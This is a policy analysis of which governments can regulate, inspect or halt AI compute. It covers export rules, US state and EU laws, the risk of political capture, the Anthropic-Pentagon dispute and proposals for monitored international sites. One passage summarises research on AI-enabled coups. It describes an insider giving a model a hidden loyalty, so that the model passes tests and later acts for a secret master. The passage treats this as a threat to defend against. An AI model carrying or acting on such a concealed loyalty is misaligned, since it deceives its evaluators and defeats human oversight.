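The percentages were loose enough that an American company could have put half of its chips abroad, while the country as a whole has 72 percent of the world's compute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the national share counts every owner's chips, but the rule seems better suited to keeping compute from leaving than to bringing it back. The rule would have kept chips under American jurisdiction, but it gave officials no new power to inspect data centers in the United States.

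Most of the Diffusion rule never applied in practice. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In May, after protests from the industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it, including the controls on model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

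In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. In May, BIS confirmed that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this requirement had been in force since November 2023.

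The main new control in the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a license before supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. BIS (2026) presented this as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule has no percentage limits on where companies keep their chips.

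"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 at half precision, that is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about one two-thousandth of Colossus 2. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among several linked sites, because the rule adds those sites together. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

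BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. A Malaysian company building a data center in Johor would generally need a license for its chips, while a qualifying American company building an identical one next door would not.

In less than two years, the United States moved from restricting where chips are located to restricting who owns and uses them. This weakens the idea that power comes mainly from location. The Bureau of Industry and Security now wants to control what happens in data centers its officers have no right to enter, and it relies on American technology and the nationality of companies to do it.

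### American companies abroad

Nationality already extends American authority well beyond American soil. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets US law enforcement use a warrant to obtain data held by an American company wherever the data center is. Richardson and colleagues estimated that the United States could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's compute. They started with an estimate that 54 percent was in the United States and added the 48 percent of the remainder that American companies appeared to operate, measured by investment:

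0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The 54 percent covers large cloud data centers of all kinds. For AI compute, a better starting point is Epoch AI's 72 percent, leaving out the 10 percent in China, where American companies operate very little. If American companies operate 48 percent of the remaining 18 percent, their total share is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48 ≈ 0.81.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the effect of spreading compute out. If the American share fell to 50 percent while China stayed at 10, the result would be 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.48 ≈ 0.69. The United States would lose 22 points of territorial authority but only 12 points of authority overall, because American companies would still run much of the compute that had moved.

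The two kinds of authority aren't equally strong, because a host country could refuse to cooperate or give the operator the opposite order.

### Laws that follow the developer or the market

The main laws on frontier AI safety apply to a developer because of how much computing went into its model or because it offers the model in a certain market, and the location of the chips matters little.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
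|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the developer makes models available in New York | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, transparency reports, disclosure to the state | Technical documentation, and for the strongest models testing, risk reduction and security |
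| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

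In California and New York, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. California's attorney general enforces the state's law, SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model, so the law covers risks from a model that the company has trained but not yet sold. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

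According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law exempts companies that only host or use models developed by others. A data center owner that only rents out its chips therefore has no duties under the law, even though it may be the only company able to switch them off. Legislators placed the responsibility on developers, and their statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to the care that developers take in development and deployment.

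Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find that a company's published account of its safety practices is false, which a state that only collects reports might miss.

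The EU's computing threshold for extra duties is a tenth of the American one, so a cluster that takes 15 days to reach the American threshold would reach the EU's in a day and a half. The AI Act applies to any company that sells models in the EU, and companies based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through remote access or its source code, and have it restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. California and New York mostly require disclosure, and neither state requires a license to train a model or sends inspectors into data centers.

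These laws also mean that a developer can face different rules within one country. A developer whose chips are all in the United States may have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, although the federal government has tried to override such state laws.

Lawsuits are another way to reach a developer, and they require no authority over its hardware. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (*Claims Journal*, 2026) reports that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices. A month earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling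 Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes their claim that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI defends its protections for young users.

The San Francisco court may well refuse to stop an entire industry's research. But any order it granted would bind the companies themselves, and could cover their training in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. A company that ignored the order would risk fines and the loss of its American assets.

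### A model trained in Texas and sold in Europe

Suppose a company based in San Francisco trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips it rents in a Texas data center owned by another American company. The developer earns $20 billion a year and sells the model in New York and the EU. An employee then reveals that the developer has concealed a serious safety incident and is already training a more powerful version.

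California can demand the incident report that the developer should have filed, and its attorney general can sue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the developer earns in about 26 minutes. New York can impose similar fines, but neither state's officers have the power to enter a building in Texas.

Texas, where the building is, has few rules about this kind of danger. Its AI law applies to anyone who develops an AI system in the state, but mainly bans systems intended for particular harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. A 2025 state law requires new data centers that use 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for disconnecting them when the grid is short of power, but it gives officials no authority to stop an AI training run because the model is dangerous.

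The European Commission can demand documents and test the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million, and have the model withdrawn from sale in Europe. If the company runs the model on servers in Frankfurt to give European customers faster answers, German authorities can reach those servers, but none of these measures would stop the training run in Texas.

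The US government is the only authority in the example with the developer, the data center owner and the building all on its territory. If investigators had evidence of a federal crime, they could get a warrant to search the site and seize records. To halt training simply because it was dangerous, they would need a court order or a law authorizing them to do so.

| Authority | Demand documents | Fine | Enter the data center | Halt |
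|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York | Yes | $1 million or more | No | Through a court order against the developer |
| Texas | Yes, under its own laws | Up to $200,000 per violation of its AI law | With a warrant | Physically able, but lacks a law for this purpose |
| US government | Yes, by subpoena or warrant | If the developer broke federal law | With a warrant | Through a court order, or directly if a law allows it |
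| European Commission | Yes | Up to $600 million | No | Sales in the EU, but not training in Texas |

The largest fine comes from the European Commission, the authority farthest from the chips. The Commission's influence depends on how much a developer wants European customers. A developer could stop offering its model in Europe overnight, and the Commission would then lose most of its influence over the developer's next model. A developer with chips in Texas would find it much harder to leave the state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments find it easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into their country than with one that serves them from abroad. They still think the home countries of the leading developers have the first claim on setting the rules.

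### Which powers need the hardware at home

If the same developer had trained the same model in Abu Dhabi, the powers of California, New York and the European Commission would be unchanged. The US government could still demand records from the developer, fine it, and seek a court order to stop it. But American officials could not enter the data center, seize servers or have the power cut unless the Emirati government agreed.

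The location of the chips matters mainly when the developer or the data center owner lies or refuses an order, or when the company has lost control of its own systems. Otherwise, they could send inspectors the records and switch off the chips themselves. An inspector who suspects that a company has left a training run out of its records needs to see the machines. If an operator ignores a court order to disconnect a server, the court can threaten the company with punishment, but the server stays on until someone disconnects it.

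A government needs the hardware on its own soil only for physical powers: entering without the owner's consent, installing monitoring equipment, seizing machines and disconnecting them by force. It can get the same access abroad by treaty, but the host country can delay or withdraw it. The powers to demand documents, fine a company, test its model remotely and ban the model's sale depend on authority over the developer or its market.

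Control over the territory where the chips sit can also be a government's only power over a foreign developer. If a developer with no American office or customers rented chips in Texas, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be hard to enforce against it. American officials with the right legal authority could still order the data center's owner to disconnect the developer.

Physical control is most useful before training ends. Once the developer has sent the finished weights to servers in several countries, shutting down the Texas site doesn't remove those copies. To use its territorial power to keep a dangerous model from spreading, a government therefore has to know about the training run while it is under way.

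Concentrating compute in the United States increases the amount that the American government can inspect or shut down by force. Other governments gain no comparable power. The European Commission can fine a developer just as heavily wherever the chips are, but if a cluster is built in Texas instead of Portugal, European authorities can't enter it without American consent.

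## The case that one jurisdiction invites political capture

A government that can inspect or shut down most of the world's AI compute can also decide not to, or can use that power for something other than safety. People who worry about political capture, whether by the industry or by the host government itself, accept that a government has more control over compute inside its borders. They object that if that one government neglects or misuses this power, nobody else can step in.

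### How capture would happen

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation that suits them. A safety rule might cost each of five companies billions of dollars while making each citizen only slightly safer, so the companies have far more reason to fight the rule than any citizen has to defend it. They fund election campaigns, hire former officials and supply technical knowledge that the regulator lacks. In time, officials come to share the companies' view, or legislators cut the regulator's powers. With AI, officials may need little persuading, because many of them already want the industry to grow quickly and stay ahead of China's.

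If ten countries had equal shares of compute, companies would have to defeat a rule in all ten to free all their chips from it, but if one country hosts all the compute, they only have to defeat it there.

The host government can also misuse its power over developers. It grants export licenses, signs defense contracts and in an emergency can order companies to supply it. It could use those powers to make a developer drop its limits on using its models for surveillance, or to get a model that nobody else may use. A developer with its staff and chips in the country couldn't easily refuse or leave. The officials who regulate AI would work for the same government and might not dare to object.

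Even an honest and competent host may set rules that are too weak for everyone else. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. Suppose a safety rule would cost American companies $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. Americans would receive about $4 billion of that benefit, and the other $96 billion would go to people who can't vote in American elections. A government that counted only its own citizens would reject the rule, although it would leave the world as a whole $90 billion better off.

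Spreading the compute across countries wouldn't fix this by itself. Suppose ten countries each have 4 percent of the world's people and a tenth of the compute. A country that adopts the rule alone pays $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm, but only $0.4 billion of that harm would have fallen on its own citizens, so it has the same reason to refuse as the single host did. If all ten adopt the rule, each pays $1 billion and spares its own citizens $4 billion of harm. Spreading the compute therefore helps only if the countries can make an agreement and hold one another to it.

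Other governments can still try to persuade a single host. In the invented example, $6 billion in compensation would be enough to change the host's mind, and the rest of the world would gain $96 billion. Other governments could also threaten to close their markets, as the European Union can. In either case, the host still makes the decision.

### One project and one country

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analyzed a related kind of concentration in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), asking what would change if all the leading Western developers merged into one project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

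A merger would end the race between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this would help much, because regulation could also slow down separate companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, for instance when companies scrutinize one another's systems. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. If the West pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead and use the extra time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralize its own work in response, or try to delay the Americans by blockading Taiwan. Pausing a project that the government had set up to beat China would also be politically hard.

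The merged project would have far more power than any company has now. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its malpractice, and without competition it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the US government. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one president, so the White House can involve itself more closely in each project when there are fewer of them.

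Information security mainly means preventing theft of the model weights. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and access to the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and with more effort. Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects would probably protect the weights from less capable attackers, but are less sure that it would stop China.

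Their best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, since good security might be possible only in a single project, or governments might prove unable to regulate competing companies. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) below 10 percent, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. They think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

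Hadshar and Davidson were writing about the number of projects, and only part of their argument applies to the number of countries. The United States has several competing developers, so rivals can still expose one another's failures and have reason to sell their best models. The race between Western companies also continues. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about government involvement still applies, because a single president has authority over all of these companies. But by their reasoning, each company should be more independent than a merged project would be, because that authority is spread over several developers.

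The security argument depends little on how many countries host the sites. Ten sites in one country have about as many entrances and employees as ten sites in ten countries. But a single government can impose the same security standard on all ten, and foreign host governments might want their own access.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize power. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some failed because those people refused. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

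"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three dangers. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests and later acts for whoever it secretly serves. A few people could keep exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The paper's proposed defenses include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

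Those defenses are mostly domestic. Giving Congress and the courts access to the same models as the White House would do more to prevent an American coup than putting data centers abroad would. Compute abroad matters more if a coup succeeds, because a new dictator in a country with 72 percent of the world's AI compute would have much more power over other countries than one in a country with 10 percent. But if ten countries each had enough compute to make such a coup possible, someone could attempt one in any of them. Concentration is dangerous because a single coup could have worldwide effects, even if coups became no more likely.

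### How much the US economy depends on AI construction

A government may hesitate to regulate an industry that supports its economy. Companies and their suppliers now spend roughly $840 billion a year on American data centers and the computing and communications equipment in them, about 2.5 percent of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that this construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

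The effect is small because the country imports most of the equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, data center spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went to imports. The part produced at home is

1.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.33 percent of GDP,

close to the model's result. The rise in AI companies' share prices made households richer and led them to spend more. Including that, the total effect is about 0.6 percent of GDP, or roughly $200 billion a year.

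In the model, if both the construction and the stock gains ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. That would hurt, but it would be far from a recession. Furman warns that this is only one model, and it doesn't count productivity gains. Two other papers point the same way. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that the contribution to growth shrinks once they allow for imports, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged that AI's effects on productivity were small so far.

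Politicians may believe the dependence is much greater. Furman himself calculated that without data centers and related technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). This kind of calculation overstates the dependence, because if companies hadn't bought the servers, the country wouldn't have imported them either. Official growth figures add to the impression of dependence. In the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew at a 3.4 percent annual rate, and investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4 percent. President Trump responded that the country was "doing unbelievably well" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

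The stock market probably creates more political pressure than GDP does. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out in 2022, so a rule that hurt them would also hurt many voters' retirement savings.

The companies have even more to lose. By Bloomberg's count, which The Next Web reported in October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. A company that has signed a lease has to pay whether or not a regulator lets it use the chips. The pressure could also grow. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that construction and equipment will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of American GDP a year.

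Hosting data centers doesn't guarantee a country most of the economic benefit. Three-quarters of the extra American spending goes to foreign suppliers. Places that make chips and servers, such as Taiwan, therefore also have an interest in light regulation, even though they host little of the compute.

### What Washington has done since 2025

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, share their safety test results with the government, and report any computing cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit rating. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finalized it.

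The revocation of the executive order shows how fragile oversight can be when a single country hosts most AI computing. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and its new president ended mandatory federal reporting with one signature. He could do so easily because the reporting rule had never been an act of Congress. The revocation is weaker evidence of industry capture, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised voters that the order would be repealed.

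The administration then turned to the states. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then the administration has tried to override such laws mostly without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also worked on bills.

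| Federal move | Date | Content | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Task force to challenge state AI laws in court; less broadband money for states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling on whether federal law overrides a state AI law |
| White House framework | March 2026 | Asks Congress for a light national standard | No statute |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | June 2026 | Overrides state AI laws for three years | No statute |
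| Federal Trade Commission statement | July 2026 | Argues that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws | Proposed for public comment |
| FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan | 2026 | Bars new state duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Sponsors redrafting it to keep stricter state laws |

None of these moves has repealed a state law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to repeal one. But federal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court victory. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices to the public. The center complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.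 However, Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the original and had already delayed it in 2025.

A national law wouldn't necessarily weaken oversight. The June draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's November summary of the FRONTIER Act described a federal minimum that states could exceed. Under such a minimum, a new administration couldn't remove California's stricter rules, though a later Congress could.

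The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. American data center construction, at $840 billion a year, spends that much in a little over an hour. The fund wants one national standard for AI, and the first opponent it named was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Spending like this can also influence legislators who are never targeted, because they can see what happens to their colleagues.

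AI companies don't all agree on regulation, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. This is closer to a contest between companies than to the united industry that simple accounts of capture assume, but AI companies provide the money in both cases.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The strongest American evidence that a host government might misuse its power comes from a dispute over military use of Anthropic's model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

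Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't deal with the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. The restrictions were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

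On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. The 2023 executive order, issued by the previous administration, had relied on the same law to make developers report their training runs. A new administration was therefore able to threaten a company's own safety limits with a power that had been used to oversee AI companies.

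Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, writing that they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it and had shown no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

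The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation. It ruled 2 to 1 on September 25 that Hegseth had acted reasonably, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted his concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is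 likely because the full court has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute can be seen as an elected government refusing to let a private company decide how the military works. That is a serious argument and justifies buying from someone else, but it doesn't explain why contractors should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defense. The ultimatum is also hard to explain as a security measure, because the military shouldn't force a company to supply its product if the company is too dangerous to use.

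The dispute complicates Hadshar and Davidson's argument for keeping several projects. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Competition gave the government a way around Anthropic's safety limits, which it wouldn't have had if Anthropic had been the only supplier. Having several developers checks a government's power only if more than one is willing to refuse.

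The government used only contracts and its authority over American companies, and it would have had both even if all of Anthropic's chips had been in Portugal. The location of the chips would have mattered only if the government had gone much further and tried to seize the hardware or run Claude against the company's will. The case is therefore good evidence that a host government may turn against a developer, but weak evidence that concentrating compute made this possible.

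### States, courts and voters

In a federation, other authorities can act when the national government doesn't. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier developers after the federal government stopped requiring reports, so American oversight in late 2026 is stricter in some ways than it was under the 2023 order. Judge Lin blocked the action against Anthropic within a month. In November 2026, voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them and gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress starting in January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

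Smith says AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign, so the election isn't a clear verdict on it. But investors seem to have expected the result to affect technology companies, whose stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after it. At the least, the industry's money didn't secure a friendly Congress.

These checks have gaps. State disclosure laws don't let officers into a data center in another state, and judges often defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did in April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during an active military conflict. Courts can also be slow. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the ultimatum, and at the current pace the world's stock of AI compute grows by about 60 percent in that time.

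This defense of a single host is also in tension with the case for having one. A single jurisdiction is attractive because one government can decide quickly and enforce its decision everywhere, but a federation resists capture because its many authorities can obstruct one another. A federation that lets California keep a safety rule federal officials dislike also lets Texas resist one they want, unless Congress has given the federal government clear authority.

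None of these institutions represents people in other countries. A French citizen can benefit when California requires an incident report, but has no vote there.

### Whether dispersal would lead to laxer rules

Governments that compete for data centers might keep weakening their rules to attract them. Even small differences in those rules could matter. In the Carnegie model of data center costs by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, two three-month delays for safety inspections in the Emirates would cancel the country's lead over the United States.

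Governments compete over money, and American states offer large tax incentives. There is much less evidence that they compete to have the weakest AI safety rules. New York and Illinois followed California's law and didn't try to undercut it. Colorado weakened its law under pressure from lawsuits and its own businesses, and there is little sign that it was trying to lure data centers from another state.

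Europe is a more worrying example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by more than a year. The Commission said technical standards weren't ready, but it also presented the delay as part of a campaign to make European companies more competitive. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Carmakers had to meet California's strict emission standards to sell cars there, and once they did, other governments found it easier to adopt the same standards. The EU AI Act could have a similar effect, because a developer can't avoid it by moving its chips.

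Rules that apply to the data center itself, such as requirements to admit inspectors or install monitoring equipment, are easier to escape because a developer can build in another country. If compute spreads to more countries, any competition to offer lax rules is most likely to be over inspection and monitoring, unless the host countries agree on a common standard. There is little direct evidence either way, because hardly any government yet requires inspections that a developer would want to escape.

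### China as the second host

In China, which has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, the state has more power over the industry. In 2020 its regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a huge financial technology company, days before trading was to begin. The next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. A government that can do this is less likely to lose control of its regulators to the industry.

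But the same government writes the rules, controls the courts and can demand almost anything from a developer. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The measures give officials tight control over what chatbots say about politics, but they don't apply to models that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, including dangerous models that a developer keeps for internal use. California's SB 53 does cover models kept for internal use.

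China's rulers have great power over the country's AI companies, but they also want the industry to grow, and they relaxed their 2023 measures before issuing them. The draft would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version, published three months later, requires providers only to take effective steps to improve them.

A Chinese developer that refused a demand from the military would have little hope of winning in court, while Anthropic won one of its two cases and can still appeal the other. Moving compute from the United States to China would make it less concentrated in one jurisdiction, but would put more of it under a government with fewer checks. The risk of capture depends on the host country's institutions as well as its share of compute. A second powerful host is useful to a country like Brazil, which has no vote in either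 country, only if the two hosts compete for its support or agree to let outsiders inspect their compute.

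## The case for a few monitored sites in several countries

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs or large plants to make material for them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, proposed to end both monopolies. Five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote it for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run every part of the atomic industry that could lead to a bomb, and spread its plants over several countries.

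A similar arrangement for AI would keep most compute at a few inspected sites divided among several countries. This is nearly the reverse of today's pattern. With eight equal sites, two in each of four countries, the Herfindahl index would fall from about 0.53 to 0.25 for countries and rise from at most 0.02 to 0.125 for sites. To hold all of today's AI chips, each site would need about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as Colossus 2 has.

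### Strategic balance

An international authority that owns a plant can't defend it against the host country. The consultants thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but expected it to be little more than a token. For protection, they relied instead on having plants in other countries. The Authority's charter would fix where its plants and stockpiles went, to keep "a strategic balance" among nations. A government that seized the plants on its territory would break the agreement without gaining a lead, because other governments would have similar plants on theirs.

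The consultants saw only two ways for other nations to feel secure while everything remained at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Those nations could trust American intentions or start secret atomic programs of their own.

Balance would be little use if a seized plant could produce an arsenal in a week, because the host country could use the weapons before anyone else caught up. The consultants estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. To preserve that delay and give other countries time to prepare, they wanted the Authority to keep stockpiles small, design its plants to pose as little danger as possible, and store material in forms unsuitable for bombs.

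A seizure would also be obvious, because no one would need an expert to interpret soldiers expelling the international staff. By contrast, inspectors might argue for months over whether a plant's accounts were a few kilograms short. The consultants put great weight on danger signals that the public could understand.

Security considerations would determine which countries got the dangerous plants. The host country could choose the site within its borders and would receive the plant's electricity, so it would have a reason to want one.

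### Why the 1946 plan failed

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left the timetable for the transition to negotiation. It said that American plants would stay where they were for the time being, and that the United States would still be well placed in atomic weapons if the plan broke down partway. This reassured Americans but gave the Soviet Union a reason for suspicion. The Soviet Union would have to let surveyors into its territory early, because the Authority's first big task was to take control of uranium and other raw materials, but the United States would give up its bombs later, on a date not yet set.

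Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it harder to accept by adding swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterward. According to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, the negotiations lasted until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a much weaker body.

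Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the episode that the original report depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. That cooperation never came, so nobody learned whether strategic balance would have worked. The failure is evidence of how hard it is to agree on such a plan, particularly when the leading country wants to give up its advantage last.

### Consolidation under the MIRI draft

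Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at all intellectual work, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to prevent that. The United States and China would lead it, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs it.

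The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 applies. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted, and companies can keep using existing models. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods.

Article V deals with the location of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between them that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or work together over a network.

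| Subject | What Article V requires |
|---|---|
| Location | Every covered cluster in a declared facility, open to monitoring |
| Deadline | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Register | Location, type, number and connections of all chips in covered clusters, updated at least every 90 days |
| Transfers | 14 days' notice, and approval by the technical body |
| Broken or surplus chips | Treated as working until inspectors certify their destruction |
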